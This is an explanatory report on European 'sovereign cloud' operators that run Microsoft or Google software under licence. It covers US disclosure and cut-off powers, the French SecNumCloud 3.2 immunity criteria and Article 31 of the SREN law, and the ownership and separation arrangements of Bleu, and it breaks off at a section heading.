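# European sovereign clouds that run US technology: Bleu, S3NS, Delos Cloud and the custody of frontier model weights

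## The US legal powers and the European answer to them

Cloud computing means renting storage, processing power and software over a network from a company that owns and runs the machines. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hold about 70% of the European market, according to France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes. *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Latombe, 2026), a report to the French National Assembly, cites that figure and adds that European providers' share fell from 27% in 2017 to 16% in 2021, although their revenue more than doubled.

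US authorities can order a US cloud company to hand over a public agency's data or to stop serving the agency. Several European companies sell a partial remedy under the label "sovereign cloud". They run Microsoft's or Google's cloud software under licence, in their own data centres and with their own staff. The European company is the operator, and the US company is the supplier. In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a plan to serve OpenAI's models to German public agencies through one of these operators, Delos Cloud. That plan raises the question of who would hold the model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model, and who would hold the keys to them.

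### The layers of a cloud service

A cloud service has several layers, and the effect of a US order depends on who controls which of them. When a US company runs the whole service, the usual division is this:

| Layer | What it does | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Houses the machines and keeps strangers out | The US company, a local subsidiary or a landlord |
| Servers | Store and process the data | The US company |
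| Control plane | Creates accounts, starts servers, grants permissions | The US company, often from several countries |
| Software updates | Repair faults and change how the other software behaves | The US company, which writes and distributes them |
| Customer data | The files, emails and databases themselves | The customer decides what goes in; the US company holds the copies |
| Encryption keys | Make stored data readable | The US company by default, the customer under some contracts |

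Access to the control plane gives the most immediate power. An administrator with sufficient rights can copy a customer's disk or open a mailbox from another continent. Control over updates gives a slower kind of power. The company that writes them can change what the software does with data, and few customers have the source code or the time to check. A cloud that stops receiving updates keeps running for a while, but newly discovered security holes stay open.

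### Microsoft Ireland and the CLOUD Act

Between 2013 and 2018 Microsoft and the US government fought over whether a warrant covers emails that a US company stores abroad. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, set out the facts in *Microsoft v. United States* (2016). In December 2013 a magistrate judge issued a warrant for the contents of one email account, after finding probable cause to believe that someone was using it for drug trafficking. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to retrieve the emails, which were in a Dublin data centre run by a wholly owned subsidiary.

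The emails were in Dublin because Microsoft stored accounts near the country that users named when they signed up, partly to make the service faster. It did not check their answers, and the choice of location had little to do with law. Microsoft acknowledged that staff in some of its US offices could still use a database program to collect account data from any of its servers in the world.

The government argued that the warrant worked like a subpoena, so the company receiving it had to hand over whatever data it controlled, wherever that data was stored. Microsoft replied that Congress had chosen the word "warrant" in the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law under which the warrant was issued, and that warrants traditionally apply only within the US. The magistrate judge and a district judge agreed with the government. The appeals court reversed their decisions in July 2016, because US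 courts presume that a statute applies only within the US unless Congress indicates otherwise, and it found no such indication in the 1986 Act.

The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, *United States v. Microsoft Corporation*, but Congress changed the law before the justices could rule. The CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act), signed on 23 March 2018, added section 2713 to title 18 of the U.S. Code. Under that section, a company that provides communication or remote computing services must preserve, back up or disclose customer communications and records "within such provider's possession, custody, or control", whether they are "located within or outside of the United States". Prosecutors obtained a new warrant for the same account, and on 17 April 2018 the Court declared the case moot.

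Whether a company must produce data now depends on whether it falls under US jurisdiction and whether the data is in its possession, custody or control. The second condition is the standard US test, and it applies regardless of the country where the data is stored. The European operators' promises depend on the legal question of whether this test covers a supplier whose software runs on someone else's machines.

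The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), maintains that the CLOUD Act gave investigators no new power. It points out that many US courts had disagreed with the Second Circuit, and that the Budapest Convention on cybercrime already requires its more than 60 member countries to have the power to compel companies on their territory to produce data the companies control. To obtain the contents of an account, investigators still need a warrant from an independent judge, based on probable cause of a specific crime and describing the data precisely. US law does not allow them to use these warrants for bulk collection. The department accepts that a warrant may cover foreigners' data and may conflict with foreign law. If there is a conflict, prosecutors can narrow the request or go through the other government. If they still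 pursue the warrant, a US court would weigh the interests of both countries.

The comparison with other countries is legally fair. Spain and Belgium, both on the department's list, also claim authority over data that companies store abroad. But neither is home to companies that hold most of Europe's cloud market. Latombe likewise concludes that the American laws get their reach from the dominance of American firms.

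### Section 702 and secrecy orders

The CLOUD Act serves criminal investigators. US intelligence agencies have a separate power under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which since 2008 has covered the communications of non-Americans outside the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification that sets out how the agencies will choose targets and handle what they collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. The agencies may then direct US providers to help with the collection, and no judge approves the individual targets. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net, cites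 official statistics that put the number of targets in 2025 at an estimated 349,823.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress could not agree on a renewal, but collection continues. The law keeps existing directives in force until they run out, and the court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March 2026. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* cites a calculation by the Brennan Center for Justice, a US advocacy group, that the certification expires on 17 March 2027. The court can still hold a provider in contempt for refusing to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported on 20 November that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner were pushing for renewal before the newly elected Congress sits.

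Neither outcome would give a European ministry much protection. The main amendment under debate would require agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected material for Americans' communications, but it would not change the rules for foreigners. If section 702 ends permanently, the agencies can still ask the court for individual surveillance orders under an older part of FISA. They would have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and a foreign government is a foreign power by definition.

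Customers may never learn that the US government has requested their data. In criminal cases, section 2705(b) of title 18 lets a judge forbid the provider to tell the customer about a warrant, for as long as the judge thinks fit. Syfert's *Microsoft Corp. v. United States*, a page in a case-law index, quotes a 2018 decision of the federal district court in Washington on this power. The intelligence court's orders are classified. A cloud provider can therefore keep a contractual promise to warn its customer of government requests only where US law allows it.

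### The conflict with Article 48 of the GDPR

Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, allows a foreign court's or authority's demand for personal data to be recognised in the EU only if it is "based on an international agreement". One example is a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one state asks another to gather evidence. A company that hands over personal data from Dublin in response to a US warrant may break EU law, but if it refuses, a US court may hold it in contempt.

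The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, applies Article 48 to orders that arrive directly at a company in the EU (*Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR*, 2025). The article does not apply when US authorities serve an American parent company and the parent then asks its European subsidiary for the data. The Microsoft Ireland case followed much the same pattern. The subsidiary must still comply with the rest of the GDPR, so it needs both a legal basis for handing over the data and a permitted ground for sending it out of the EU. The Board says that a request from a foreign authority is neither of these in itself.

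One possible legal ground for transferring personal data outside the EU is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission declares that a country protects such data well enough. The Commission adopted one for certified US companies in July 2023. Latombe challenged it in the EU's General Court and lost in September 2025. His report quotes the Cour des comptes, which considers the decision useful to business but no protection against extraterritorial laws. For non-personal data, the EU's Data Act of 2023 requires cloud providers to take technical, legal and organisational steps to prevent foreign government access that would conflict with EU law.

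These European rules expose companies to fines for handing data over, but a US company that controls the data can still do so, and any fine would come after the handover.

### Disclosure orders and cut-off orders

Latombe's report distinguishes between the legal risk that foreign law forces a company to hand over sensitive data and the operational risk that public bodies lose access to software they depend on. The US measures behind these risks are disclosure orders and cut-off orders.

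A disclosure order compels a company to hand over data. For example, a US prosecutor investigating bribery in an arms sale could obtain a warrant for the mailbox of a French ministry official and serve it on the American company that hosts the mailbox. The ministry's email would keep working, and the official might suspect nothing.

A cut-off order makes a supplier stop providing a product or service. If the US government put the same ministry on a sanctions list, for example, the American company would have to close the ministry's accounts and stop sending it updates or renewing its licences. The company would hand over no data, but the ministry's staff could no longer log in.

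A disclosure order works only if the company can get at the data, so an engineer can defeat it by removing the company's administrators, remote connections and copies of the keys. A cut-off order requires no such access, because it applies to anything the customer still has to obtain from the company. A cloud that no American employee can enter may still depend on American licences, security updates and technical support. Article 48 does not help against a cut-off either, since it governs transfers of data and a cut-off involves none.

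### Why European storage and the provider's encryption fall short

US cloud companies often respond to European concerns by offering to keep data in European data centres. This can speed up service and simplify compliance with the GDPR's rules on data exports, but it offers little protection against a US disclosure order, because section 2713 applies wherever the data is stored. Using a local subsidiary adds little protection if the parent can still reach the data, as Microsoft could in Dublin.

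Encryption is a better defence, but it depends on who has the key. Providers routinely encrypt the disks in their data centres, which protects customers if a disk is stolen. A provider that also holds the key can decrypt the data for a court as easily as for the customer. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* compares two American services. Apple lists photos, email and device backups in its cloud among the things that a FISA order can require. When the messaging service Signal received a grand jury subpoena in a criminal case in October 2026, it could supply only the date the account was created and the date it last connected. The article infers that section 702 can reach cloud data whose keys the provider holds, while end-to-end encrypted content, which only the users can decrypt, stays unreadable. Apple's list supports this inference.

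Many providers also offer "customer-managed" keys. The customer creates the key and can revoke it, but the key often sits in the provider's own key service, and the provider's software uses it whenever it opens a file. Customers can prevent this for stored data by keeping the key on separate equipment that they own. But a server that searches a mailbox or feeds a document to an AI model ordinarily needs a readable copy in memory, and whoever administers the server may be able to take that copy. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this with hardware that keeps memory encrypted even from the administrator. No arrangement of keys protects against a cut-off order, since a customer who holds every key still cannot use a service that the provider has shut off.

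### A licence to a European operator

According to Latombe, the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement bars European governments from using tender clauses about a bidder's nationality, so they cannot refuse a company for being American. They may set security requirements, however, and can therefore require any bidder to offer a service that foreign law does not reach. A French law of 21 May 2024 does this for the state's sensitive data, although in February 2026 the government had still not published the decree needed to apply it in full. ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, tests cloud services against detailed criteria of this sort in its SecNumCloud qualification.

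Licensing US cloud software to a European operator is an attempt to meet such requirements while keeping the software that public servants already use. The operator provides the data centres and administrators, runs the control plane and holds the keys, so the US supplier should have nothing to hand over if served with a US warrant. Only the supplier can write updates, but the operator can test them before installation and decline them.

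Three operators have taken this route. Bleu, a joint venture of the French telecoms group Orange and the French consultancy Capgemini, runs on Microsoft's software. S3NS, also French, runs on Google's software. The defence and electronics group Thales controls it, and Google holds a minority stake. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of SAP, brings Microsoft's cloud to German public agencies.

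## SecNumCloud 3.2: the French criteria for immunity from non-European law

ANSSI issued the first applicable version of SecNumCloud in December 2016, as a set of security requirements for companies that host other organisations' data. It follows the structure of ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and adds rules of its own. The main addition in version 3.2, published as *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), was protection against non-European law. The immunity criteria take up about a page, in section 19.6, but they depend on technical requirements elsewhere in the document, because a company could satisfy every rule about shareholders and still give foreign engineers access to its systems.

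### Section 19.6, clause by clause

Under clause (a), the service provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in an EU member state. This excludes a US company that hosts French data in its own name. The clause would offer little protection on its own, since Microsoft's Dublin subsidiary was also a European company and its US parent could still retrieve the emails.

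Clause (b) therefore limits any shareholder based outside the EU to 24% of the capital or votes, and all such shareholders together to 39%. Indirect holdings count, so an American fund cannot avoid the limits by buying through a Luxembourg company. For shares traded on a regulated market, ANSSI counts only shareholders who have declared a large holding under French company law, which requires a declaration from 5%, so a listed French company can have any number of American shareholders below that threshold.

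The same clause limits the influence of shareholders with small stakes. Non-EU shareholders may not hold a veto under a contract or the company's articles, and they may appoint some, but not most, of the members of its management or supervisory bodies. The clause is aimed at the "control" part of the US test of possession, custody or control, under which a US court can order a parent company to produce data held by a subsidiary that takes its instructions.

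ANSSI gives no reason for the two figures. French company law presumes that a shareholder with more than 40% of the votes controls a company if nobody else has more, and 39% is just below that. The caps leave a small gap, because in a French *société anonyme*, the usual form for large companies, a little over a third of the votes is enough to block a change to the articles. That power comes from statute rather than a contract, so non-EU shareholders with 35% between them would keep it.

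Clause (c) matters most to operators that run US software. If the provider relies on a company based outside the EU, or on one that such a company owns or controls, that company must have no technical means of obtaining the data. The clause therefore covers both Microsoft and its French subsidiary. The protected data includes technical records about customers, such as logs, user directories, certificates and access settings. Otherwise, a supplier with no access to an official's files might still be able to tell a US prosecutor when the official logged in. A supplier's promise not to look at the data would not satisfy the clause or release the supplier from a US court order.

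Clause (d) is the only one that addresses cut-off orders. A non-EU supplier must guarantee the provider continuous autonomy of operation, unless the supplier is itself SecNumCloud-qualified. ANSSI defines this autonomy as the ability to keep the service running with the provider's own skills, or with services available from at least two other companies. The definition works well for hardware repairs, which a competitor can take over, but badly for Microsoft's or Google's code, because nobody else can write the updates. An operator of US software therefore has to rely on its own engineers to keep the installed version running, and the standard does not specify for how long.

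Other requirements in the same document depend on a continued supply of software. The provider must keep its software licences valid, use software that still receives security fixes, and hold maintenance contracts that deliver them. A cut-off order that ended the licence and the updates would eventually put the provider in breach of the standard.

Clause (e) requires the service to respect fundamental rights and the EU's values, and the assessment can take into account the provider's links with a foreign government. This gives ANSSI a ground for refusing a company that passes the shareholding test but works closely with a foreign state. Clause (f) gives the provider one month to tell customers about any legal, organisational or technical change, such as a takeover bid from a US company, that may affect its compliance with section 19.6.

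SecNumCloud 3.2 allows for some remaining risk, although "immunity" is a convenient label for these criteria. Section 5.3 requires the provider to list, in a separate document, the residual risks from non-European laws that aim to collect customers' data without their consent. Customers can ask to see the provider's assessment.

### Staff and keys

The provider must check the background of everyone involved in the service, in proportion to the sensitivity of the data. Section 7.1 requires stricter checks on administrators who could raise their own privileges, work without leaving a trace, or alter the logs. The provider must make sure that nothing in their past is incompatible with the job. Nationality is not a criterion. Administrators use machines reserved for administration. Section 19.2 requires them to work from inside the EU, where the provider must also store and process all customer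 data.

The provider must encrypt stored data, but the rule has the narrow purpose of preventing anyone from recovering the data from a discarded disk or from storage space reassigned to another customer. In most kinds of service, each customer needs at least one key of its own. The provider must protect the keys in a secure software or hardware container, or keep them on a separate medium. Only a certification authority in an EU member state may issue the certificates that machines in the infrastructure use to recognise one another, and the master keys must be generated in the EU with the provider present.

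These measures keep the keys away from the US supplier, but the operator still has them. ANSSI acknowledges that the standard relies on contractual commitments and gives no strong technical guarantee against the provider itself accessing the data. Customers who want more protection must add encryption that they control. A French ministry that moves from Azure to a qualified operator is therefore trusting a European company instead of an American one, and a French court can punish that company if it misuses the data.

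### A software update

Suppose Microsoft issues a security fix for control plane software that a French operator runs. In Microsoft's own cloud, its engineers can install the fix directly. Under SecNumCloud the fix takes a longer route:

1. It arrives on machines that the operator runs and maintains, in a zone separated from the rest of the infrastructure. This is the main requirement of section 12.10.
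2. The operator checks that the fix is authentic and harmless, and deletes it if necessary. The inspection system records what it does, and its own code must be open to audit.
3. The operator tries the fix on a pre-production system. If the installation could affect security or availability, it tells customers when the work will take place and what to expect.
4. If the change is large enough to endanger the security of the service, as a new infrastructure component might be, the operator has to commission a review from an independent auditor that holds a separate ANSSI qualification.
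5. The operator keeps a history of software versions, so that it can rebuild the system as it stood on an earlier date.

An operator can easily check that an update is authentic, because its digital signature shows that the file came from Microsoft and that nobody has altered it since. It is much harder to establish that the update is harmless. Scanning and testing can find known malware or suspicious behaviour, but no inspection can fully rule out a function that a competent author has hidden in a genuine update, and an operator under pressure to close a security hole has little time to look for one.

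Checks on outgoing data provide a second chance to catch a hidden function. Section 12.14 requires the operator to be able to inspect everything that leaves the infrastructure, including billing information and the logs sent to a supplier after a fault, and to remove whatever could compromise customers' confidentiality. This inspection also takes place in a separate zone, on the operator's own machines. A hidden function would have to get past the incoming checks, find the data and then send it out in a form that looked like a billing record. If the supplier's software sent back encrypted reports that the operator could not read, the operator probably could not meet the requirement.

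### A request for remote support

Suppose a ministry cannot open a shared mailbox and the operator's engineers cannot find the cause. They want help from a specialist at the supplier's offices in the United States. They first send the specialist an error log, which goes through the section 12.14 inspection to remove any names or message subjects.

If the log does not resolve the problem, the specialist may need to see the system. Under section 9.7, which covers support involving customer data, the operator must first obtain the ministry's explicit consent. A specialist outside the EU may connect only through a secure gateway, a machine between the specialist's computer and the system. A screened person watches the session in real time and can forbid an action or demand an explanation. The operator logs everything the specialist does as administrator actions and withdraws the access afterwards.

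Section 12.13 sets similar rules for remote work on the infrastructure itself, such as repairing a failing storage controller. A technician who has not passed the operator's strict screening must use a supervised gateway, which must prevent leaks. Section 12.13 does not specify where the technician must be, but it treats the work as administration, which section 19.2 confines to the EU. On a strict reading, the American specialist could help with a customer's problem from Seattle, but for an infrastructure repair would have to travel to Europe or advise by telephone.

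The gateway stops the specialist from copying a mailbox, but he can still read what appears on the screen. When the supplier is a US company, this creates a conflict between section 9.7, which allows such access with consent, and clause 19.6(c), which bars the supplier from having any technical means of obtaining the data. An operator can most safely satisfy both by reproducing the fault with dummy data, without opening the ministry's mailbox.

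### How ANSSI grants and withdraws the qualification

A provider applies to ANSSI for a particular service. *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*, by LSTI, one of the evaluation centres, describes a process with four milestones, the first of which is ANSSI's acceptance of the application. The evaluation centre then draws up a plan, which an ANSSI officer must approve. Its auditors use a grid of minimum checks for each requirement and record deviations and the evidence for each finding. They send the results to ANSSI, which decides.

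A private certification body usually decides whether to award an ISO 27001 certificate, which attests that a company manages information security systematically. For SecNumCloud, the private centre only reports its findings, and the state agency ANSSI decides. ANSSI warns that its standard and ISO 27001 are not equivalent. SecNumCloud also covers matters that security certificates normally don't, above all who owns the company.

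After qualification, the provider must run a three-year audit programme with at least one audit a year by an ANSSI-qualified auditor. Over the cycle, the auditors examine sample configurations for every type of server and equipment and try to break into internet-facing administration interfaces. The contract must also allow ANSSI to audit the service. A customer who believes the provider has broken a requirement can complain to ANSSI, which can suspend or withdraw the qualification or narrow its scope. If the service loses the qualification, the customer may leave without penalty.

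A qualified provider may still sell unqualified services, so ANSSI advises customers to require a qualified service in their contracts. Qualification does not entitle the provider to hold classified defence information, and restricted government documents and health data remain subject to additional rules.

### From a circular to a legal obligation

Until 2026 most of this was binding only by instruction or by contract. On 5 July 2021 the prime minister issued a circular setting out the "cloud at the centre" doctrine, which told the government to use the cloud by default for all new digital projects (Szczepanski 2026, *Trusted Cloud*). For sensitive data on commercial clouds, the circular called for a SecNumCloud qualification and immunity from non-European law. Eight months later, SecNumCloud 3.2 turned the immunity requirement into criteria that an auditor can check. But a circular is an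 internal instruction to ministries, so a ministry that ignored it broke no law.

Parliament included the doctrine in Article 31 of the SREN law of 21 May 2024, on securing and regulating the digital space. In a written reply to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the government said the article repeats and strengthens the circular's principles. Article 31 applies to central government departments, state agencies and certain public interest groups (bodies through which public institutions run a joint service) when they use a private cloud provider. It does not cover clouds that the state runs itself, such as the finance ministry's Nubo.

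The obligation applies only if two conditions hold. The data must be particularly sensitive, meaning that the law protects it as secret or the state needs it for essential tasks such as national security, public order or the protection of health. A breach must also be likely to harm public order, public security, people's health or lives, or intellectual property. A police intelligence file would meet both conditions, while a ministry's canteen bookings would meet neither. Much ordinary administrative correspondence is harder to judge, and the department concerned has to classify it.

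The article needed a decree to take full effect. An Assemblée nationale tracker gave November 2024 as the planned date. The government notified the European Commission of a draft, the Premier ministre's *Projet de décret relatif à la protection des données stratégiques et sensibles*, under a procedure that lets other member states comment on national technical rules. The prime minister signed decree 2026-272 on 14 April 2026, and it came into force three days later.

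According to Digital Policy Alert's *Decree No. 2026-272 on sensitive data protection in cloud services* (2026), the decree names six public interest groups, among them the digital health agency, the centre for secure access to data and the national registration system for social housing applicants. ANSSI must write security requirements in ten domains, including protection against unauthorised access by the authorities of non-EU countries. Providers prove compliance by holding an ANSSI qualification or an equivalent certification from the EU or the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

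The last step was an order from the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, that made version 3.2 of SecNumCloud mandatory for hosting the state's most sensitive data in private clouds (Boero, 2026, *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire*). The order took effect around 22 August 2026, ten days before the French company OVHcloud announced the qualification of its public cloud (Boero, 2026, *Le géant français OVHcloud décroche la prestigieuse qualification SecNumCloud*).

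The exemptions cover projects already under way with a non-compliant provider. A department can obtain a one-year exemption and renew it for as long as no compliant offer exists in France. Once one exists, the exemption may last up to 18 months. These terms are generous, and how long a department can remain exempt depends largely on what counts as a compliant offer. A department that uses forty Azure services will argue that a French cloud offering only twenty of them is not a replacement.

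Article 31 does not cover local authorities such as town halls and regional councils. The bill on which Latombe reported would bring many of them in. According to a working paper of the Assemblée nationale, the Senate's version leaves out communes with fewer than 30,000 inhabitants and gives the rest a year to prepare. The requirement is also spreading beyond the state. LSTI reports that the private platforms handling France's new electronic invoices must choose a SecNumCloud-qualified service if they use a cloud host.

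### The Health Data Hub

The French state created the Health Data Hub in 2019 to give researchers access to French medical records, and hosted it on Microsoft Azure. Opponents asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to suspend the hosting. The court refused in October 2020, but accepted that US intelligence agencies might ask Microsoft for the data. The health minister then promised to move the platform off Azure within about two years. It was still there when Parliament passed the SREN law, and the dispute over its host had slowed its growth.

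Suppose that the hub's contract is with an Irish subsidiary of Microsoft, as European customers' contracts generally are. Under section 19.6, the subsidiary would pass clause (a) because its seat is in the EU, but fail clause (b) because its American parent owns all of it. It would also fail clause (c) unless Microsoft cut its own engineers off from the control plane, and clause (d) because no operator could carry on if the parent stopped the service. Storing the records in Paris and encrypting them more strongly would not change any of these results, except possibly the one for clause (c).

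Azure did hold HDS, the certificate that France requires of companies hosting health data. According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, HDS has required storage in the EEA since a revision in April 2024, along with documented safeguards where a non-EEA country could gain access to the data, but it has no rules on shareholding or governance. AP-HP's *Décret n° 2026-209 du 24 mars 2026* (2026), a notice from the legal department of the Paris public hospitals, describes a further decree that requires hosts to keep health data in the EU or EEA and tell customers what they do about the risk of access by non-EU states. A US-owned host may therefore continue to operate under the health rules if it discloses the risk, whereas Article 31 excludes it.

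Article 31 covers the hub, according to another government reply to the Assemblée nationale. The hub is due to move to a SecNumCloud-qualified host by the end of 2026, which Mondaq describes as a requirement of the SREN law. OVHcloud's public cloud has been qualified since September, so the government can no longer argue that no qualified public cloud exists. If the move is delayed, the 18-month exemption looks like the more likely legal justification.

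### The charge of protectionism

US cloud companies and US trade officials object that the criteria shut foreign firms out of a market in the name of security. Their best argument is against the shareholding caps. An American provider that stored everything in France, employed screened staff there and left the keys with the customer would still fail because of who owns it. A provider with a Norwegian or Swiss majority shareholder also fails clause (b), although such owners pose no obvious threat. A wholly French company with a large US business passes, even though a US court may well be able to summon it.

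ANSSI also gives the critics an argument by advising customers to encrypt their data so that the provider itself cannot read it. If customer-controlled encryption is enough protection from a French operator, an American company may ask why it is not enough protection from an American one.

Customer-held encryption protects stored files but not data in use, so it still matters who can give orders to the administrator. The caps limit ownership because it is the usual way to acquire control, which is the test under US law. Assessing each foreign state's laws and intentions would be more precise than a flat percentage, but it would require ANSSI to decide which governments France trusts. The standard names no country, and it regulates foreign software without banning it. S3NS, for example, runs Google's technology and has obtained the qualification.

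Some Europeans have the opposite complaint about that outcome. Szczepanski asks whether the standard can shape a European market without undermining Europe's own companies. A French firm that wrote its own cloud software gets the same label as an operator that pays licence fees to Google, although a US cut-off order would disrupt updates only for the operator that relies on Google.

On balance, the caps are a crude but defensible proxy for legal control, though they favour European owners. The technical requirements, which make clause (c) credible, are harder to call protectionist because European providers must meet them too.

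### The shortage of qualified services

The second, practical objection is that the law obliges departments to buy qualified services when few exist. ANSSI qualifies services one at a time, so a provider with a qualified server-rental service may have no qualified database or AI service to go with it. Software publishers have to adapt too. LeMagIT's *SAP décline une « souveraineté à la carte »* (2026) reports that SAP's full range will not be available in SecNumCloud-qualified environments until 2029. A department already running an affected SAP product elsewhere could, in principle, renew its exemption every year until then.

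More qualified services have become available since the decree. LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud : le cloud public d'OVHcloud et l'IaaS de Numspot obtiennent la qualification* (2026) reported two additions on 1 September, OVHcloud's public cloud and a service from the French company Numspot that rents out servers and storage. OVHcloud (2026) plans to extend its qualified platform across its European regions. Le Monde Informatique's *Orange muscle son offre SecNumCloud* reports a further qualification, for dedicated infrastructure, at Orange Business, which belongs to the same group as one of Bleu's two parents. In another reply to the Assemblée nationale, the government pointed to subsidies from its France 2030 investment plan for companies expanding their qualified services.

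ANSSI has responded by making the process more predictable without changing the requirements. It published the evaluation grid, which applicants used to see only after ANSSI had accepted their application. LSTI, which earns money from these audits, expects better-prepared applications as a result, but says the official grid takes auditors more time than its own did. ANSSI defends the central scheme by arguing that cloud services come as finished packages, so individual customers can hardly negotiate security terms or audit the provider regularly.

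These steps alone do not widen the range of services. A department can rent qualified servers from a French cloud and still find no qualified version of the office software its staff use every day. Bleu set out to offer Microsoft 365, the package of email, documents and video calls that most ministries know.

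## Bleu: Microsoft's cloud run by Orange and Capgemini

Bleu sells French organisations Microsoft 365 and Azure, Microsoft's platform for renting servers, databases and other computing services, from data centres that Microsoft neither owns nor runs. Capgemini and Orange announced the project in May 2021, according to Mobile Europe's *Capgemini and Orange’s trusted cloud j-v Bleu begins commercial operations*. They needed EU merger clearance before they could set up the company, and obtained it on 12 June 2023, six weeks after filing. The European Commission's clearance decision, *Case M.10855* (2023), describes how the venture works, although the Commission blacked out much of the Microsoft contract as business secrets.

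### Ownership and licence

Capgemini and Orange each hold 50% of Bleu's capital and votes, so either can veto its budget, its business plan or the appointment of its senior managers. Bleu has its seat in France, recruits its own staff and sets its own prices. Microsoft has no shares and no seat on the board. Bleu should therefore easily meet SecNumCloud's caps on non-EU shareholders, but the technical requirements are harder.

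Microsoft's role is to license its software to Bleu, which can then run Azure and offer Microsoft 365 alongside it. The licence is exclusive for sovereign cloud services sold to "Eligible Customers". The Commission describes these customers as French public and private bodies that the state has designated as operators of vital importance or of essential services, including energy companies and hospitals. No other cloud company can offer them a comparable sovereign package of Microsoft products, but Microsoft can still sell them its ordinary cloud.

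The exact limits of this class are a business secret. At the commercial launch, Capgemini and Orange (2024) also listed the French state, public agencies and regional authorities as intended customers. Jean Coumaros, Bleu's chief executive, says in Capgemini Research Institute's *From Policy to Platform* (2026) that the agreement with Microsoft also lets Bleu serve its French clients' subsidiaries elsewhere in the EU. The class may grow because a new EU cybersecurity directive, NIS2, replaces the category of essential service operators with one that covers about 15,000 French organisations, including nearly 1,500 local authorities and related bodies. Whether they all become eligible depends on the wording of the licence.

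### Why the Commission saw no decisive influence

Under EU merger law, a company controls another if it can exercise "decisive influence" over it, which roughly means the power to determine its strategy. The Commission concluded that Microsoft would not have this power over Bleu and so would not count as a controlling company alongside the two French parents. Microsoft would have no say in Bleu's budget, business plan, investments or choice of managers, and its technical advice would not give Bleu strong incentives to follow Microsoft's directions. The Commission accepted that Bleu could not operate without the licence. But because the licence runs for a long, undisclosed period, the Commission considered that Microsoft could not influence Bleu by threatening not to renew it.

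This reasoning works for a commercial dispute but not for a cut-off order, which could force Microsoft to stop supplying Bleu in any year of the licence, even if Microsoft wanted to continue.

A US court considering a disclosure order would ask whether Microsoft has possession, custody or control of the data, which is a different test from decisive influence. Microsoft could have no say in Bleu's strategy and still be able to retrieve a customer's mailbox, for example through a remote connection left open after a repair. The Commission wrote that data in sovereign clouds is not subject to subpoenas from outside the EU, but it was describing the product and did not test the claim. Much of its analysis concerned competition, particularly whether Orange and Capgemini could squeeze out rivals by bundling Bleu with their IT and telephone services.

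The Commission also had no reason to examine the parents' own exposure to US law. Capgemini works in 50 countries, and Orange's shares were listed in New York when Bleu opened for business in January 2024. Coumaros refuses to serve companies outside the EU because expanding into the US could expose Bleu to the laws it is meant to shield customers from. Both parents have American ties, so Bleu has to keep customer data away from them as well as from Microsoft.

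### Separation from Microsoft's global cloud

Orange Business' *Cloud de confiance*, a white paper for organisations planning a move to Bleu, describes two data centres in France, with more to follow. Three fibre links, on separate routes within France, connect each of them. Bleu's two regions (groups of data centres) have no connection to Microsoft's Azure regions. Bleu therefore has to run its own copy of the control plane, and an administrator of Microsoft's public cloud should have no account on it.

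Bleu's teams work around the clock from two centres, in the Paris region and near Rennes, under French employment contracts. They maintain the hardware, run the services and networks, support customers and staff Bleu's security monitoring centre. This matches the original plan reported by Converge Digest, under which only Bleu's own staff in France would operate the cloud.

Customers have to rebuild part of their set-up because each one needs a tenant on Bleu, a closed area with its own accounts, permissions and settings, even if it already has one in Microsoft's public cloud. Orange Business counts more than 200 security recommendations for a Microsoft 365 tenant, which involve over a thousand settings. It expects most customers to use both clouds for a long time and their administrators to manage each tenant separately. Entra ID, Microsoft's directory service, synchronises users' identities,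 and the customer decides how closely to link the environments.

These links can weaken the protection. If a ministry moves one sensitive department to Bleu and leaves everyone else on Microsoft's public cloud, Microsoft still holds the accounts and sign-in records of the staff who stayed behind, along with a copy of every email the sensitive department sends them. A US warrant served on Microsoft could cover all of this without involving Bleu. Customers therefore need to decide which correspondence has to move together, and the white paper recommends mapping users and sensitive data before a migration.

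Consultants at Orange's cybersecurity subsidiary recommend strong encryption, with keys stored in tamper-resistant hardware security modules. Customers with restricted government data can also install ANSSI-certified encryption equipment between their offices and Bleu's data centres, so that Orange, which carries the traffic, cannot read it. This equipment protects data only on the way to Bleu, so customers still have to trust Bleu's administrators.

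Microsoft's updates must pass the inspection that SecNumCloud requires for any outside supplier's software. Coumaros says the standard demands full control over data coming from and going to Microsoft, all of which must be "known, expected, and audited". This complicates threat detection. Microsoft's security tools work well because they collect reports of attacks from customers worldwide. Bleu can import the resulting warnings like other updates, but reports sent to Microsoft could reveal something about a customer's systems. Stricter control of outgoing data may therefore make these tools less useful to Bleu's customers.

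Microsoft's technical support is harder to assess because the Commission removed nearly all the details from the published decision. Readers cannot tell whether Microsoft's engineers may watch or join a repair session, or what they receive when Bleu reports a fault. An auditor checking Bleu against SecNumCloud would have to examine these arrangements.

### From the announcement to general availability

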